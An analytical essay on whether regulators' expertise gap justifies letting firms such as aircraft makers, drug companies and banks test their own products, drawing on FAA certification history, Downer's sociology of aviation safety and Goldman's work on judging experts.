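# The expertise gap as a reason to let regulated firms test their own technology

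## The argument and where regulators have used it

In several industries, a company cannot legally sell a product until a public agency approves it, but the agency leaves most of the testing to the company. Regulators approve aircraft and medicines this way, and large banks do something similar when they calculate their own risks for their supervisors. The arrangement seems odd at first, because legislatures create these agencies so that the public doesn't have to trust the maker, yet the agencies rely a good deal on what the maker tells them.

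The usual defence of letting regulated firms test their own technology is that the maker understands the product and the agency does not, or not well enough to test it. The *expertise gap* is the difference between what a regulated firm knows about its technology and what its regulator knows. *Delegation* is a regulator's transfer of testing, inspection or approval work to someone else, here usually the regulated firm. Justifying delegation by the expertise gap requires more premises than people usually state, and regulators have often delegated for quite different reasons.

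### Three arrangements

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies the design of each new type of civil aircraft in the United States, then the manufacturer's production system, then every aircraft that enters service. The applicant runs the ground and flight tests itself, as Chief Justice Warren Burger (1984) explained for a unanimous Supreme Court in two cases over fatal aircraft fires. FAA employees or their representatives then examine the results. Many of these representatives are *designees*, people or organisations that the FAA authorises to make findings on its behalf and that the manufacturer often employs or owns. One company can therefore employ both the engineer who produces the evidence and the engineer who accepts it. People outside the FAA were doing more than 90 percent of certification tasks, according to a 2013 government report cited in Brookings's *Boeing crisis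 illustrates risks of delegated regulatory authority*.

In drug approval, by contrast, the company tests its drug in the laboratory and in animals, then in people, and sends the evidence to the drug centre of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), as the agency explains in *Development & Approval Process*. A team of government physicians, statisticians, chemists and pharmacologists there reviews the data and decides whether to approve the drug. The FDA generally expects two well-designed trials, in case the first result was due to chance or bias. It does only limited research of its own, and it states in *Frequently asked questions about CDER* that it does not "develop, manufacture or test drugs".

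Banks must hold capital, a cushion against losses, in proportion to their risks. An *internal model* is a bank's own statistical model of those risks, which it uses to calculate the capital its regulator requires. The Basle Committee on Banking Supervision, in its *Overview of the Amendment to the Capital Accord to Incorporate Market Risks* (1996), agreed to accept such models for losses from movements in market prices. Each day the model estimates the bank's "value-at-risk", the loss it should exceed only one time in a hundred over ten trading days. The bank's capital charge is the higher of the previous day's figure and three times the average over the last sixty business days. The Committee chose a multiplier of three partly because it doubted the models, which rely on past prices and simplified statistics. Supervisors also compare each model's forecasts with actual results, and raise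 the multiplier if the model does badly.

### How expertise became a reason in aviation

American aviation law let the government rely on reports from manufacturers' employees from the start. The *Air Commerce Act of 1926* allowed the Secretary of Commerce to demand full details of an aircraft's design and the calculations behind it. The same clause allowed him to accept, "in whole or in part", reports from qualified people employed by the manufacturers or owners, though Congress gave no reason for this.

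According to the FAA's chronology of the programme, though, the first designees were fifty doctors, with no aircraft to sell, who became Aviation Medical Examiners in 1927. Any competent physician can examine a pilot, so an agency that is short of doctors can recruit them from anywhere. Designated engineering and manufacturing inspection representatives followed in 1940. The engineering representatives, as Burger described them, were typically manufacturers' employees who knew a design in detail because they worked on it every day. An agency that needs such detailed knowledge of a particular design has to go to the company that produced it.

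In September 1950 the U.S. Congress (1950) gave delegation a clearer legal basis. A new section of the Civil Aeronautics Act let the government delegate both certification testing and the issuing of certificates to "properly qualified private persons", and rescind any delegation at any time for any reason. The FAA's chronology gives one motive for the change in an unattributed quotation: "FAA was clearly in need of private sector expertise to keep pace" with a growing industry. That wording cannot date from 1950, because the FAA was created in 1958, and the statute contains nothing like it. The best-known early statement of the expertise argument therefore looks like a later gloss, although officials at the time may well have made the point in other terms.

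Six years later the Civil Aeronautics Administration, the FAA's predecessor, let established makers of light aircraft certify much of their own work through a designated employee, under *Delegation Option Procedures for Certification of Small Airplanes, Gliders, Engines, and Propellers* (1956). In 1965 the FAA extended the authority from such employees to whole corporations. By January 1972 Jack Brooks, who chaired the House subcommittee on government activities, had received what he called "fragmentary information of very serious import" about the scheme. He asked Congress's auditors, the General Accounting Office (GAO), to investigate.

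The GAO found design weaknesses in light aircraft that the government had certified as airworthy. Most of these aircraft had been certified under delegation. One manufacturer learned in 1961 that fuel could stop reaching the engine in certain manoeuvres. The FAA first recorded the problem in 1965 and required warning placards in 1968. In 1972 the manufacturer announced a modification kit, but owners did not have to install it. These findings are weaker evidence against delegation than they look, because the auditors had mostly picked aircraft with known handling problems and the government had been directly involved in developing and testing some of them. Nobody counted how many sound aircraft were certified under each procedure. The auditors had a stronger case against the rules, which were so general that a manufacturer testing its own aircraft also made the first decision about what the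 rules meant.

The House Committee on Government Operations published the subcommittee's hearings as *FAA certification of light aircraft* (1973). Brooks almost certainly said at these hearings, on 12 or 13 June, that "it appears the regulated are regulating themselves", a remark recorded in the FAA's chronology. He wanted exceptionally critical oversight. The FAA's Administrator replied that the law had "recognized the practical necessity of utilizing the technical capabilities of the private sector". This could mean that industry knew things the FAA could not learn, or only that industry had more engineers. The chairman of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes, thought that the problems his agency had seen generally lay in how the FAA ran the programme, not in the idea itself.

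The FAA kept expanding the programme, authorising repair organisations in 1978 and creating a new class of airworthiness representative in 1983. The FAA (2005) then merged its schemes for organisations into one, the Organization Designation Authorization (ODA). Under an ODA, the company holds the authorisation and a unit of at least two people inside it does the FAA's work. Of the 36 commenters on the proposal, eleven supported it and fourteen, including United Airlines and the air traffic controllers' union, opposed it. Several opponents cited past trouble with designees. The FAA answered that they overstated the problems, that designated organisations' approvals were as good as its own, and that nothing in the rule amounted to self-certification. It published no comparison to support the claim about quality. By 2019, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Delegation of Federal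 Aviation Administration Certification Authorities to Aviation Manufacturers* (2019), slightly more than 80 of about 1,600 manufacturers held an ODA, and eleven of those could do type certification work, which concerns the design itself.

### Expertise, cost and speed

Regulators also argue that delegation costs the public less and gets products approved faster. Both can be good reasons, but neither has anything to do with who understands the technology, and they are the main ones in the aviation record. The FAA acknowledges in its chronology that it justified each expansion of the programme by faster service and lower government costs. The GAO recorded the same two aims for the light-aircraft scheme in 1973. The FAA cited expertise only in the 2005 rule, where it wrote that it had meant that scheme to draw on the "experience and knowledge inherent in a manufacturer's organization", right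 after mentioning its own limited resources. Burger also started with staffing, writing that the FAA, with fewer than 400 engineers, "obviously" could not do the review alone.

The way US aviation regulators divided the work suggests they delegated to save staff time, not because of an expertise gap. In 1956 the Civil Aeronautics Administration kept the checking of unconventional designs, and of features with a large effect on safety, and delegated the rest to manufacturers. If the expertise gap had been driving delegation, the most unconventional designs should have gone to manufacturers first, because outsiders know least about them. FAA officials told the GAO in 1973 that they had recently become more involved in delegated certification, and one reason they gave was rapid change in the state of the art.

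Other American regulators delegate work that isn't highly technical. Brookings mentions a rule under which slaughterhouse employees take over parts of hog inspection from government workers, who presumably have the expertise to do it themselves. The FAA has also cited expertise as a reason not to delegate. When the United States Parachute Association objected to designees handling parachute approvals, the FAA agreed that this would bring in less experienced people and dropped the idea.

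The distinction matters because money can fix a staff shortage or a slow queue but may not close a gap in knowledge. In 2007 the FAA asked for authority to charge fees for certification, as other agencies do for drugs and medical devices. Congress had not granted it by 2019, according to the Congressional Research Service. Some of what officials call practical necessity was therefore a budget decision. Manufacturers have been content with the result. AVweb reported that a Boeing vice-president thanked the FAA at a House aviation hearing for delegating more.

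The expertise argument appears in a purer form in banking. Alan Greenspan (1996), then chairman of the US central bank, argued that markets had grown complicated "in ways that risk-based capital rules cannot handle". In a speech that October, which the Federal Reserve (1996) published, he added that some balance sheets were "already becoming historical artifacts", out of date as a guide to the next day's risk. On this view, banks know more partly because their information is more current, and hiring more skilled examiners would not close that part of the gap. American Banker, in *Greenspan Tells Regulators to Stop Playing Politics with Capital Rules*, later reported that he urged regulators to embrace banks' internal models because "it's what is inevitable". The Basle Committee said more modestly that its own scheme began as a response to "the industry's request".

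### The argument in five premises

Written out in full, the argument from the expertise gap runs as follows.

1. The firm knows more about its technology than the regulator does.
2. The regulator cannot catch up at acceptable cost.
3. A valid test needs that knowledge.
4. The firm will use and report its knowledge faithfully.
5. The product must be approved even if nobody independent can check it.

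Therefore the regulator should leave the testing to the firm.

Officials state the first two premises openly. Both appear in the Administrator's appeal to "practical necessity" and in Greenspan's case for internal models. The word "acceptable" in premise 2 deserves some suspicion, because it brings cost and speed back into an argument that is supposed to be about knowledge. A legislature should decide how much cost is acceptable, and engineers have no special authority on that question.

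Premise 3 is a separate claim from premise 1, though the two are often treated as one. In 1972 the Department of Transportation hired a consultant to examine the certification of light aircraft. According to the GAO, he concluded that objective flight testing could detect the deficiencies in how the aircraft flew, and he wanted the FAA or another independent body to do that testing. A pilot can find out that an aircraft stalls badly without knowing how its wing was designed. But some other faults can be found only by someone who has seen the design, so premise 3 has to be argued separately for each test.

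Premise 4 mostly goes unstated, though regulators clearly worry about it. The FAA's answer relies on designees' legal status. It wrote in 2005 that they are "legally distinct from and act independent of the organizations that employ them". That describes how designees ought to behave, but it doesn't show that an engineer whose employer needs the certificate by spring does behave that way. In 1973 the GAO gathered a list of delegation's drawbacks, mainly from FAA field offices. One was that manufacturers could not be a fully independent arm of the FAA while they built and sold the aircraft for profit. The consultant thought a company test pilot would very rarely insist on the best possible flying qualities unless a critical customer was pushing for them too.

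Hardly anyone states premise 5, but the conclusion does not follow without it. The first three premises, if true, establish only that outsiders cannot test the product well, which is as good a reason to withhold approval as to trust the maker. Premise 4 gives the maker's test some value, but if outsiders cannot test the product, they cannot easily confirm premise 4 either. Someone must already have decided that the product will go ahead on those terms. That decision may be reasonable for a slightly revised light aircraft, but it does not follow from the expertise gap.

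### Handing over the work and keeping the decision

The 1950 law covered both testing and issuing certificates, two powers that a regulator can delegate separately. Under full delegation the firm gets both powers, while under partial delegation it does the testing and the regulator decides whether to approve the product, as the FDA does with drugs. Objections to one form often don't apply to the other. The complaint that "the regulated are regulating themselves", for example, fits full delegation much better.

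The 1956 light-aircraft rule contained both forms. The manufacturer's representative issued the airworthiness certificate for each finished aircraft. For the design, he only declared that it complied, and the government issued the type certificate. But the Civil Aeronautics Administration had committed itself to issuing that certificate unless its own part in the process had revealed a failure, so it would have little ground to refuse if it had examined little. In 1973 the GAO found that the FAA generally certified light aircraft based on the manufacturers' representations. A regulator in that position still has the legal authority to decide, but in practice it has handed most of the decision to the manufacturers.

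The value of leaving a decision with the regulator depends first on whether its staff can follow the evidence. In a review of aircraft certification, the National Academies accepted that the FAA's staff would always be far smaller than a manufacturer's and would need help from company-employed designees. But they insisted that FAA staff must be able "to ask the right questions" and, when necessary, challenge the industry. Partial delegation therefore narrows the expertise a regulator needs but does not eliminate the need for it.

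The argument also depends on whether the regulator is willing to say no. A regulator is *captured* when it comes to serve the interests of the industry it oversees, which can happen through dependence on that industry's information. Brookings describes two other familiar routes to capture at the FAA, Boeing's influence in Congress and managers' moves between the agency and the industry, and suggests that these may help explain why some FAA managers sided with Boeing over their own engineers on the 737 MAX. Even officials who have no ties to a company and no wish to please it can end up seeing its product as the company does if every test result they read comes from the company.

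## The case that an outside regulator can never know enough

Under premise 2, the regulator cannot catch up at acceptable cost, so a legislature could still solve the problem by spending more. John Downer makes a stronger claim in *Watching the Watchmaker* (2009), a sociological study of how the FAA certifies new airliners. He argues that the agency's engineers could not make informed judgements about these aircraft "even with infinite resources". In the journal version, *Trust and technology* (2010), he argues that an "inevitable epistemic barrier", a limit on what regulators can know, forces them to delegate.

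### Firing birds into an engine

Downer's main example is the bird-strike test, which looks like one of the simplest in aviation. Before the FAA certifies a jet engine, testers run it up to high speed and fire dead birds into it from a cannon. Engines are too expensive to destroy in large numbers, so the FAA tries to recreate the worst likely collision in each test, and someone has to decide what that collision would be.

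The test speed was 200 knots, roughly an airliner's speed at take-off and landing, when most bird strikes happen. Critics pointed out that aircraft may fly at up to 250 knots below 10,000 feet, and wanted the test run at that speed. The FAA answered that a faster bird can do less damage. The spinning blades slice the bird as it enters, and the agency calculated that at 200 knots the heaviest slice would hit a blade at the worst angle. The airline pilots' union doubted that anyone had proved this.

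The bird should also strike the engine where it is most vulnerable. In most modern engines that is the front edge of a fan blade, but a heavier or faster bird can shift the greatest stress to the blade's root. On some designs the rear tip may fail first, or a blade may twist into its neighbour. Testers therefore have to work out the worst speed and the weak point together, because each depends partly on the other. The bird's mass raises the same difficulty. Testers also need ornithologists and statisticians to help determine which birds an engine is likely to hit, and how many at once.

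An engine that passes a bird strike test has survived particular birds under particular conditions. The result cannot show how well those conditions represent real flight, and the engine's safety depends on that. The bird strike test is also only one of many that an engine undergoes, and an aircraft has many other systems.

The example shows that certification takes judgement, but it is weaker evidence that only the manufacturer can supply that judgement. The FAA and the pilots' union, neither of which builds engines, argued about the 200-knot figure in a public rulemaking.

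### Knowledge that does not fit in a file

Downer thinks outsiders judge badly because they lack *tacit knowledge*, know-how that people gain by doing the work and cannot fully write down. A manufacturer could send the FAA every drawing and test report, and the agency's staff might still not know which assumptions the designers privately distrust. *The Aviation Paradox* (Downer 2017) cites the sociologist Donald MacKenzie's research on American ballistic missiles, which found that engineers who tested the missiles privately doubted that the results predicted performance in use, because they knew the assumptions behind the tests.

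The designees who assess airliner designs usually have 15 to 20 years' experience and work on the aircraft they assess, while FAA staff have nothing comparable. In 1989 an internal review found that the staff knew too little about the Boeing 747-400's flight management system to contribute usefully to its testing, and had delegated practically all the work on it.

Two other sociologists, Harry Collins and Robert Evans, distinguish two kinds of expertise. People with *contributory expertise* can do the work of a field, such as designing a fan blade. People with *interactional expertise* cannot do the work but know enough to talk seriously with those who do, translate between them and others, and tell a respected view from an eccentric one. Downer places the FAA in the second group.

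Tacit knowledge explains why disclosure alone won't close the expertise gap. It does not support the phrase about infinite resources, because tacit knowledge moves with the people who hold it. A rich enough agency could hire experienced designers, or seat its own engineers in the manufacturer's design office from the first drawing. Their knowledge would become outdated and the agency would have to keep replacing them, but the obstacle is expense. When asked about the alternative to designees, one former aviation engineer said "Oy!" at the thought of the government building a certifying organisation parallel to the existing manufacturers, which was also an objection to the cost.

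The FAA did not come close to testing how much expertise money could buy. It set up a programme of in-house specialists to take back work it had been delegating, and identified 23 fields in which it needed a specialist. Downer reports that it authorised eleven posts and filled eight. His evidence supports premise 2 as officials usually state it, with the qualifier "acceptable cost", better than it supports his own claim that the barrier is inevitable.

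### What a billion hours of testing would take

Downer's other argument is about the reliability that regulators require, and hiring more staff would not answer it. Regulators want catastrophic failures of an airliner's critical systems to happen less than once in a billion flight hours, but no feasible test can demonstrate that a system meets this requirement. Littlewood and Strigini, in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, call it probably the most frequently quoted requirement of its kind.

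Suppose that a system fails at a constant rate of λ per hour. The chance that it runs for T hours without failing is e^(−λT). To be 95% confident that the true rate is below one in a billion, testers need a T so long that a system failing at exactly that rate would have only a 5% chance of getting through:

e^(−T / 1,000,000,000) = 0.05, so T = 1,000,000,000 × ln 20 ≈ 3 billion hours.

A thousand aircraft flying day and night, without stopping for fuel or repairs, would log about 8.8 million hours a year. To pass the test, they would have to fly for some 340 years, or about 3 billion hours, without a failure. One failure would raise the required total to about 4.7 billion hours. Downer's figure of 114,000 years for a single system covers only a billion hours, and a system right at the limit, averaging one failure per billion hours, would have a 37% chance of passing a test that short.

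The same arithmetic applies to software. The NASA researchers Butler and Finelli found in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that statistical methods require an impractical amount of testing for life-critical software. Models that use the decline in failures as programmers fix faults to project future reliability did not remove the need for this testing.

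Engineers try to work around the problem with redundancy, fitting spare components so that one can fail safely. If each of two components has a one in 10,000 chance of failing in a given period, and they fail independently, the chance that both fail is one in 100 million. Testers can check the first figure and calculate the second. But failures are not always independent. Birds fly in flocks, so a strike on one aircraft engine makes a strike on the other more likely, and an exploding engine can damage the rest of the aircraft. In *When Failure is an Option*, Downer (2009) argues that such ambiguities make regulators' predictions about redundancy imperfect.

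This argument supports delegation less than it seems to, because it applies equally to the manufacturer. Boeing, like the regulator, can't fly a thousand aircraft for 340 years to find out whether a new system will fail once in a billion hours, so testing gives it no advantage on that question.

Yet airliners are about as reliable as the calculations predict. Downer says this is because experts do not really rely on the calculations. They look at how earlier aircraft performed over many millions of hours, check that the changes are small, and assume that the new model will do about as well. Manufacturers did not adopt electronic flight controls and composite materials until military aircraft had used them for decades. They also learn from crashes. Airliners have oval windows because two de Havilland Comets broke up in 1953 and 1954, after pressure tests did not reveal that rectangular windows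 caused cracks at the corners.

Concorde broke with this tradition in its wings, alloys and cruising height. Only 14 entered service, and they made about 50,000 flights in 27 years with one fatal crash. One crash is a tiny sample, but Downer calculates from this record that Concorde was roughly ten times less reliable than ordinary airliners. He thinks regulators should have refused to approve it.

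If reliability comes from the service record, much of the relevant knowledge is not tacit, and an agency can count crashes as well as a manufacturer can. The agency still needs inside knowledge to answer the narrower question of whether a new design is similar enough to the old one for the record to apply. No rule settles that question. Downer, in *What Boeing's Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety*, notes that regulators can demand more scrutiny for new designs than for "light modifications" but can never perfectly define a light modification. Where a technology has no long record, the manufacturer's experience is as limited as everyone else's. Downer (2024), in *Rational Accidents*, concludes that the success of airliners should make people doubt the safety of other supposedly ultra-reliable technologies.

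### Judging the engineers

Downer says the FAA cannot judge an aircraft directly, so it judges the people and organisation that build and test it. He calls this *second-order regulation*. In 1998, a National Research Council committee recommended something similar, urging the FAA to examine the qualifications and integrity of design organisations instead of looking for problems in particular designs.

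Regulators elsewhere also judge the people behind a technology. One at Britain's Ministry of Defence told an interviewer that a single organisation could contain some groups fit for safety-critical work and others he "wouldn't trust to program a fruit machine". A regulator in the oil industry asked contractors to consult him before replacing key people. FAA officials hear the profession's gossip through their contact with designees, including who is careful and which designs worry colleagues. Gossip is hard to verify, but Downer thinks that officials rely heavily on it and that serious doubts about a design would probably reach them this way.

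Downer persuasively describes what regulators do, but offers no evidence that the FAA judges people well, which a defence of the practice would need. The interviews and official reports Downer relies on don't compare the agency's opinions of engineers with how those engineers' work turned out. In 2004 the GAO reviewed the training of 90 FAA certification engineers and found that 43% had received little or no technical training that directly supported certification, while many had taken courses in management and human relations. Downer takes this as a sign that the agency's real job is assessing people, but the figures would be the same if the agency had simply neglected its engineers' technical training.

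### Do crashes keep manufacturers honest?

Trusting a manufacturer's engineers is easier if the manufacturer wants safe aircraft anyway. Several official reviews of the designee system dismissed worries about conflicts of interest on the ground that a manufacturer's interests are aligned with the regulator's, since crashes reduce its sales and bring lawsuits.

The DC-10 is the usual example. After a run of highly publicised accidents in the 1970s and 1980s, TWA took out full-page advertisements saying it owned no DC-10s, and American Airlines promoted routes it flew only with Boeings. Airlines around the world cancelled options to buy the DC-10, and few bought its well-regarded successor, the MD-11. The manufacturer, McDonnell Douglas, eventually had to merge with Boeing.

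Downer finds the defence credible but has doubts. If self-interest were enough to ensure safety, the FAA would not need to certify anything. A manufacturer may stake the whole company on a new model, and a failed certification can be enormously expensive, so market pressure probably affects how much risk it will accept. An engineer who helped build a system is also unlikely to be its most impartial judge.

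His own account of the DC-10 adds another difficulty. He calls the statistical case against the aircraft questionable, which suggests that airlines and passengers were punishing it for its reputation more than for a measured lack of safety. They also did so only after people had died in accidents that the threat of ruin had not prevented.

Delayed harm weakens the incentive further. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a Boeing 737 MAX 9 in flight, apparently because someone had left out the bolts that should have held it. Downer warned against drawing large conclusions from one failure, but thought it fitted accounts of a company whose managers had displaced its engineers. Boeing had built its safety record on costly choices that were hard to justify to investors, and he observed that the effects of abandoning such choices appear slowly. A manager can collect the savings long before anyone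 sees the damage. Relying on market discipline can also harm the public. The Cato Institute considered what would happen if regulators left competition from Airbus to correct Boeing's problems, and expected grounded aircraft to raise fares and lead more people to travel by road, where more of them would die.

After raising doubts about aligned interests, Downer calls criticism of the designee system "largely moot" because almost everyone agrees there are few alternatives. But a conflict of interest can do harm even if it is hard to avoid. The lack of alternatives makes the criticism moot only if one already accepts premise 5, that the product must go ahead.

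### Who counts as an expert

Second-order regulation requires the regulator to know whose opinion matters. Collins calls the small group of specialists who help settle a technical dispute the "core set", and he and Evans think an informed outsider can recognise it. Sheila Jasanoff and Brian Wynne, who also study science and its public uses, objected that this treats expertise as a fixed property when it depends on earlier choices about how to define the dispute. Jasanoff wrote that the central question in policy is often "what is going to count as relevant knowledge in the first place".

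Downer grants that the objection applies to aircraft. The FAA and the manufacturers define a safe aircraft as one that doesn't crash. Campaigners for "crash survivability" point out that about 80% of American airline accidents are survivable, meaning the impact itself need not kill. By some estimates, fire, smoke or fumes cause three-quarters of the deaths in those accidents. The campaigners want smoke hoods, cabin sprinklers and backward-facing seats. Airlines resist because of the cost and the risk of putting passengers off. An airframe designer's tacit knowledge is little help in deciding whether smoke hoods are worth the money. But if the FAA consults only people who work on preventing crashes, that question may hardly come up.

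Jasanoff and Wynne's objection limits the questions on which insiders deserve deference, but it does not show that laypeople can assess a fan blade. Downer's best-known example of a core set also supports limiting that deference. He writes that arguments about smoking and lung cancer ended only when courts and policymakers stopped counting scientists funded by the tobacco industry, although outsiders could not tell their work from anyone else's. Governments got the answer right in that case by excluding the industry's experts, whereas the designee system relies on industry experts.

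### Consulting insiders without letting them decide

A regulator's need for insiders' knowledge does not justify letting them grant the approval. Courts hear testimony from engineers without letting them deliver the verdict. Partial delegation does require regulatory staff who can follow the evidence, but they need only interactional expertise, which Downer says the FAA has. Such staff can refuse approval if they find a technical argument unconvincing, without having to prove that the aircraft is unsafe.

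The insiders also need not all work for the applicant. An engineer told Downer that the best judges of who understands a technology "are their peers". Some of those peers work for rival manufacturers or in universities, and others have retired. An agency could not use them freely, because rivals have their own interests and manufacturers guard their secrets. Still, tacit knowledge does not make these problems of confidentiality and recruitment impossible to solve.

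### Can a regulator judge integrity without technical skill?

Under Downer's solution, officials who cannot assess the technical work assess the people who do it instead. The philosopher Alvin Goldman studied the general form of this problem, which is how a novice can reasonably decide which of two disagreeing experts to believe. *Experts* (Goldman, 2001) lists five kinds of evidence that a novice might use. Each becomes less useful when the novice is a regulator and the experts all work for the applicant.

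A novice listening to two experts argue may not be able to check their claims, but he can notice when only one of them answers every objection. This requires an opponent, and in certification the applicant's engineers usually have none unless the agency finds someone to challenge them.

He can also ask whether other experts agree. Goldman shows with probabilities that a second opinion may be worth nothing. Suppose that expert X believes a claim. Expert Y's agreement adds evidence only if Y is more likely to agree with X when the claim is true than when it is false:

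P(Y agrees | X believes it, and it is true) > P(Y agrees | X believes it, and it is false).

A guru's devoted follower agrees with him whether he is right or wrong, so a thousand followers provide no more evidence than one. Ten designees who share an employer and a set of test data may likewise provide far less evidence than ten independent opinions. Professional gossip can have the same problem, since many people may be repeating one person's view.

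The value of credentials and other experts' recommendations depends on who gives them, and manufacturers usually nominate the designees. Interests and biases are often easier for a novice to discover. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs, which found unfavourable conclusions in 5% of reports sponsored by drug companies and 38% of those with non-profit sponsors. But when all the experts have the same employer, knowing about the bias does not help an official choose between them. He has reason to discount what they all say, but does not know by how much.

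Goldman thinks that track records may be the best evidence. Only an astronomer can predict an eclipse, but anyone can see whether it happens when predicted. An agency could compare an engineer's predictions with later results in the same way. For the rarest failures, though, the results come too late. If an engineer approves a system that fails once in 100 million hours, ten times as often as the rules allow, a thousand aircraft flying nonstop would take more than eleven years on average to produce the first failure. More routine predictions, such as the stress on a part in a ground test, can be checked much sooner, but only by an official who understands them.

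A designee's good record is better evidence of competence than of honesty, because the designee's employer may never have needed a false finding. To judge honesty, the agency must see what designees do when a truthful finding would cost their employer money. Counting the problems they report is not enough, since a designee who reports none may be working on an excellent design or may be letting faults through. The surest way to tell is to have someone else repeat part of the work.

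Second-order regulation can therefore reduce the number of technical staff a regulator needs, but it cannot replace them. Downer comes close to this point when he compares the FAA with health inspectors, who cannot watch every burger restaurant but can inspect a sample to check whether the rest are policing themselves honestly. He says the FAA is in a different position. If its staff really cannot repeat even a sample of the designees' work, they also lack the best way to find out which designees to trust.

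## How delegation can widen the gap it is meant to bridge

Delegation may cause some of the ignorance that, in Downer's account, forces the FAA to delegate. If so, officials who defend delegation with premise 2, that the regulator cannot catch up at acceptable cost, are citing a problem that their own policy helped create.

As new aircraft become more complex and take more work to certify, the agency would give the extra work to designees. Its own engineers would do less testing and analysis and get out of practice. They would spend more of their time reading other people's reports, which is duller, so the most capable would leave and the agency would struggle to replace them. It would then understand the next aircraft even less well and have to delegate more of the certification work. At every stage, officials could truthfully say that the manufacturer knows more than they do.

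Two reviews of the FAA, from 1980 and 1993, contain good evidence for some of these steps and very little for others.

### The work the FAA stopped doing

After a DC-10 crash in Chicago killed 273 people in 1979, the Secretary of Transportation set up a committee, directed by the National Academy of Sciences, to examine certification. Its report, the National Academies' *Improving Aircraft Safety* (1980), called the designee system "not only appropriate but indispensable". The FAA's team for a new airliner had 20 to 30 professionals, most of them with other duties, while Boeing expected to put about 4,000 engineers on its 767. Lockheed estimated that certifying a wide-body jet meant submitting about 300,000 drawings and changes. To check them all in five years, each member of a team of 30 would have had to review eight every working day, in addition to the team's work on the 2,000 engineering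 reports.

The committee accepted that designees might have a conflict of interest, but it thought several things kept this in check, including engineers' concern for their professional reputation and the FAA's practice of reserving the most critical decisions for its own staff. In 1980, FAA staff still approved all test proposals and all analyses of how systems might fail, and witnessed every major test.

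By 1993 the FAA had given up much of that reserved work. Its staff no longer approved test plans or analyses of hypothetical failures, according to the GAO's *Aircraft Certification* (1993). The committee's endorsement depended partly on the FAA keeping those tasks, so it does not automatically apply to the system the GAO examined.

The GAO's director for transport told Congress that October that FAA staff estimated they had delegated 70 to 75% of certification activities in the early 1980s (Mead 1993, also titled *Aircraft Certification*). An internal FAA study put the share at 95% for the Boeing 747-400, which the agency certified in 1989. Between 1980 and 1992, the number of designees working on new airliner designs rose from 299 to 1,287, while the number of FAA engineers and test pilots responsible for those designs rose from 89 to 117. The ratio of designees to FAA employees therefore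 rose from about three to one to eleven to one.

The FAA's own share of the work thus fell from 25 or 30% to 5%. Its staff would have been doing as much certification work as before only if the total had grown five- or sixfold within a decade. Boeing officials estimated that the work of certifying a new design had grown by as much as fivefold, but they were measuring from the late 1950s. FAA engineers were therefore probably getting less practice, though the figures are rough. One is a staff estimate for several years and the other comes from a study of one aircraft, and an "activity" could presumably be a quick check or months of analysis. The count of designees also exaggerates how much government work had moved because, as the Academy committee noted, designees mostly did reviews their companies would have wanted anyway.

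### Understanding less and delegating more

The 747-400 is the clearest case of ignorance leading to further delegation. FAA engineers knew very little about its flight management system, which operates the navigation and monitors other systems, or about ten other systems, including the brakes. For those ten, they delegated key analyses that the FAA had kept for its own staff on earlier aircraft.

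In 1989 an internal FAA review warned that the agency was already delegating as much as it could properly manage, and that delegating more would reduce its ability to understand what designees were doing. Over roughly the next three and a half years, the agency added an average of 90 designees a year and three certification staff.

Training did little to close the gap. A 1987 FAA study found that the certification workforce was three to five years behind the industry, and officials told the GAO that budget constraints had kept them from acting on the study's recommendations. Meanwhile, aircraft software was spreading quickly. The DC-10, certified in 1971, had almost none, but its successor, the MD-11, used software for many critical functions that a flight engineer had previously handled. Twelve FAA engineers in Los Angeles and Seattle were responsible for approving aircraft software, and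 only one of them took a software-related course between fiscal years 1990 and 1992.

The FAA also tried to hire expertise. The Academy committee had recommended a central engineering organisation that would start with 20 to 30 specialists and eventually absorb half to three-quarters of the agency's 318 aerospace engineers and 50 test pilots. It expected this to take five to seven years without significantly increasing the number of positions. The committee evidently thought the FAA could learn enough to supervise manufacturers well at a cost most legislatures would accept. But by 1993 the FAA's own specialist programme had only the eight people Downer mentions. The agency said it could not attract qualified experts, although it had authorised fewer than half the posts it needed.

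The FAA did not make full use of its eight specialists. One of them heard from an industry source that Boeing's proposed design for the 777 left out "crack stoppers", devices that prevent cracks in the fuselage skin from growing to an unsafe size. He intervened, and said that Boeing was reviewing its testing procedures as a result. The FAA's certification engineer had not consulted him because she believed there was no problem, and she had no guidance on when to consult a specialist. A few specialists cannot make up for weak general competence, because the other engineers have to know enough to recognise when they need one.

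### Why the engineers left

The FAA had once employed some of the leading authorities in aeronautics. Two of its staff, Scanlan and Rosenbaum, wrote one of the earliest books on flutter, a vibration that can tear a wing apart. The Academy committee thought that by 1980 the FAA contributed mainly by making companies explain their work, since engineers who had to brief government staff were less likely to overlook something important. The committee considered this useful but insufficient.

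It gave many reasons for the decline, and most concerned how the FAA treated its staff. Engineers could rarely advance without becoming managers, and they feared their superiors would not support them if they went beyond the letter of a regulation. The agency had trouble recruiting in Los Angeles, where living was expensive. Its regional office there, which oversaw Douglas and Lockheed, had gone nearly a year without a director, deputy director or chief engineer.

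Splitting certification between regional offices made things worse. Nine months after the Chicago crash, engineers in the office that oversaw Boeing had received no formal briefing on the technical issues. One office also proposed applying a new rule on minimum runway lengths retroactively, while the other did not. Boeing and Douglas both objected to the rule, each arguing that it would put the company at a disadvantage to the other.

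FAA turnover was severe by 1993. The share of engineers in Seattle's systems and equipment branch with at least six years' experience of FAA certification fell from 58% in 1987 to about 17% in April 1993. Over half the engineers primarily responsible for certifying the 777 had never taken part in a major certification project. FAA officials mostly blamed the lack of a technical career path for the turnover, and planned to create a new grade for senior engineers. Boeing officials complained that every project brought a new group of FAA staff they had to "educate".

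Still, neither review found that engineers left because designees had taken the interesting work. The Academy committee observed that newer staff expected fewer challenges than their predecessors, but attributed this to the industry's increasing specialisation and age. That part of the loop is therefore a reasonable guess about what engineers want from a job, with little direct evidence to support it.

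### Did less expertise make aircraft less safe?

The GAO did not think American airliners had become dangerous. Mead credited the manufacturers' expertise and commitment to safety for a generally good record. Between 1983 and 1992, investigators identified the causes of 122 accidents in which an airliner was damaged beyond economic repair. Design, systems or structure caused 16 of them, or 13%, while flight crew errors caused 84.

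This evidence supports delegation, though it is less informative about the most heavily delegated aircraft. The 747-400 and the MD-11 had not had such an accident, but the FAA had certified them only in 1989 and 1990. Many of the decade's accidents presumably involved older designs, certified when the FAA did more of the work itself.

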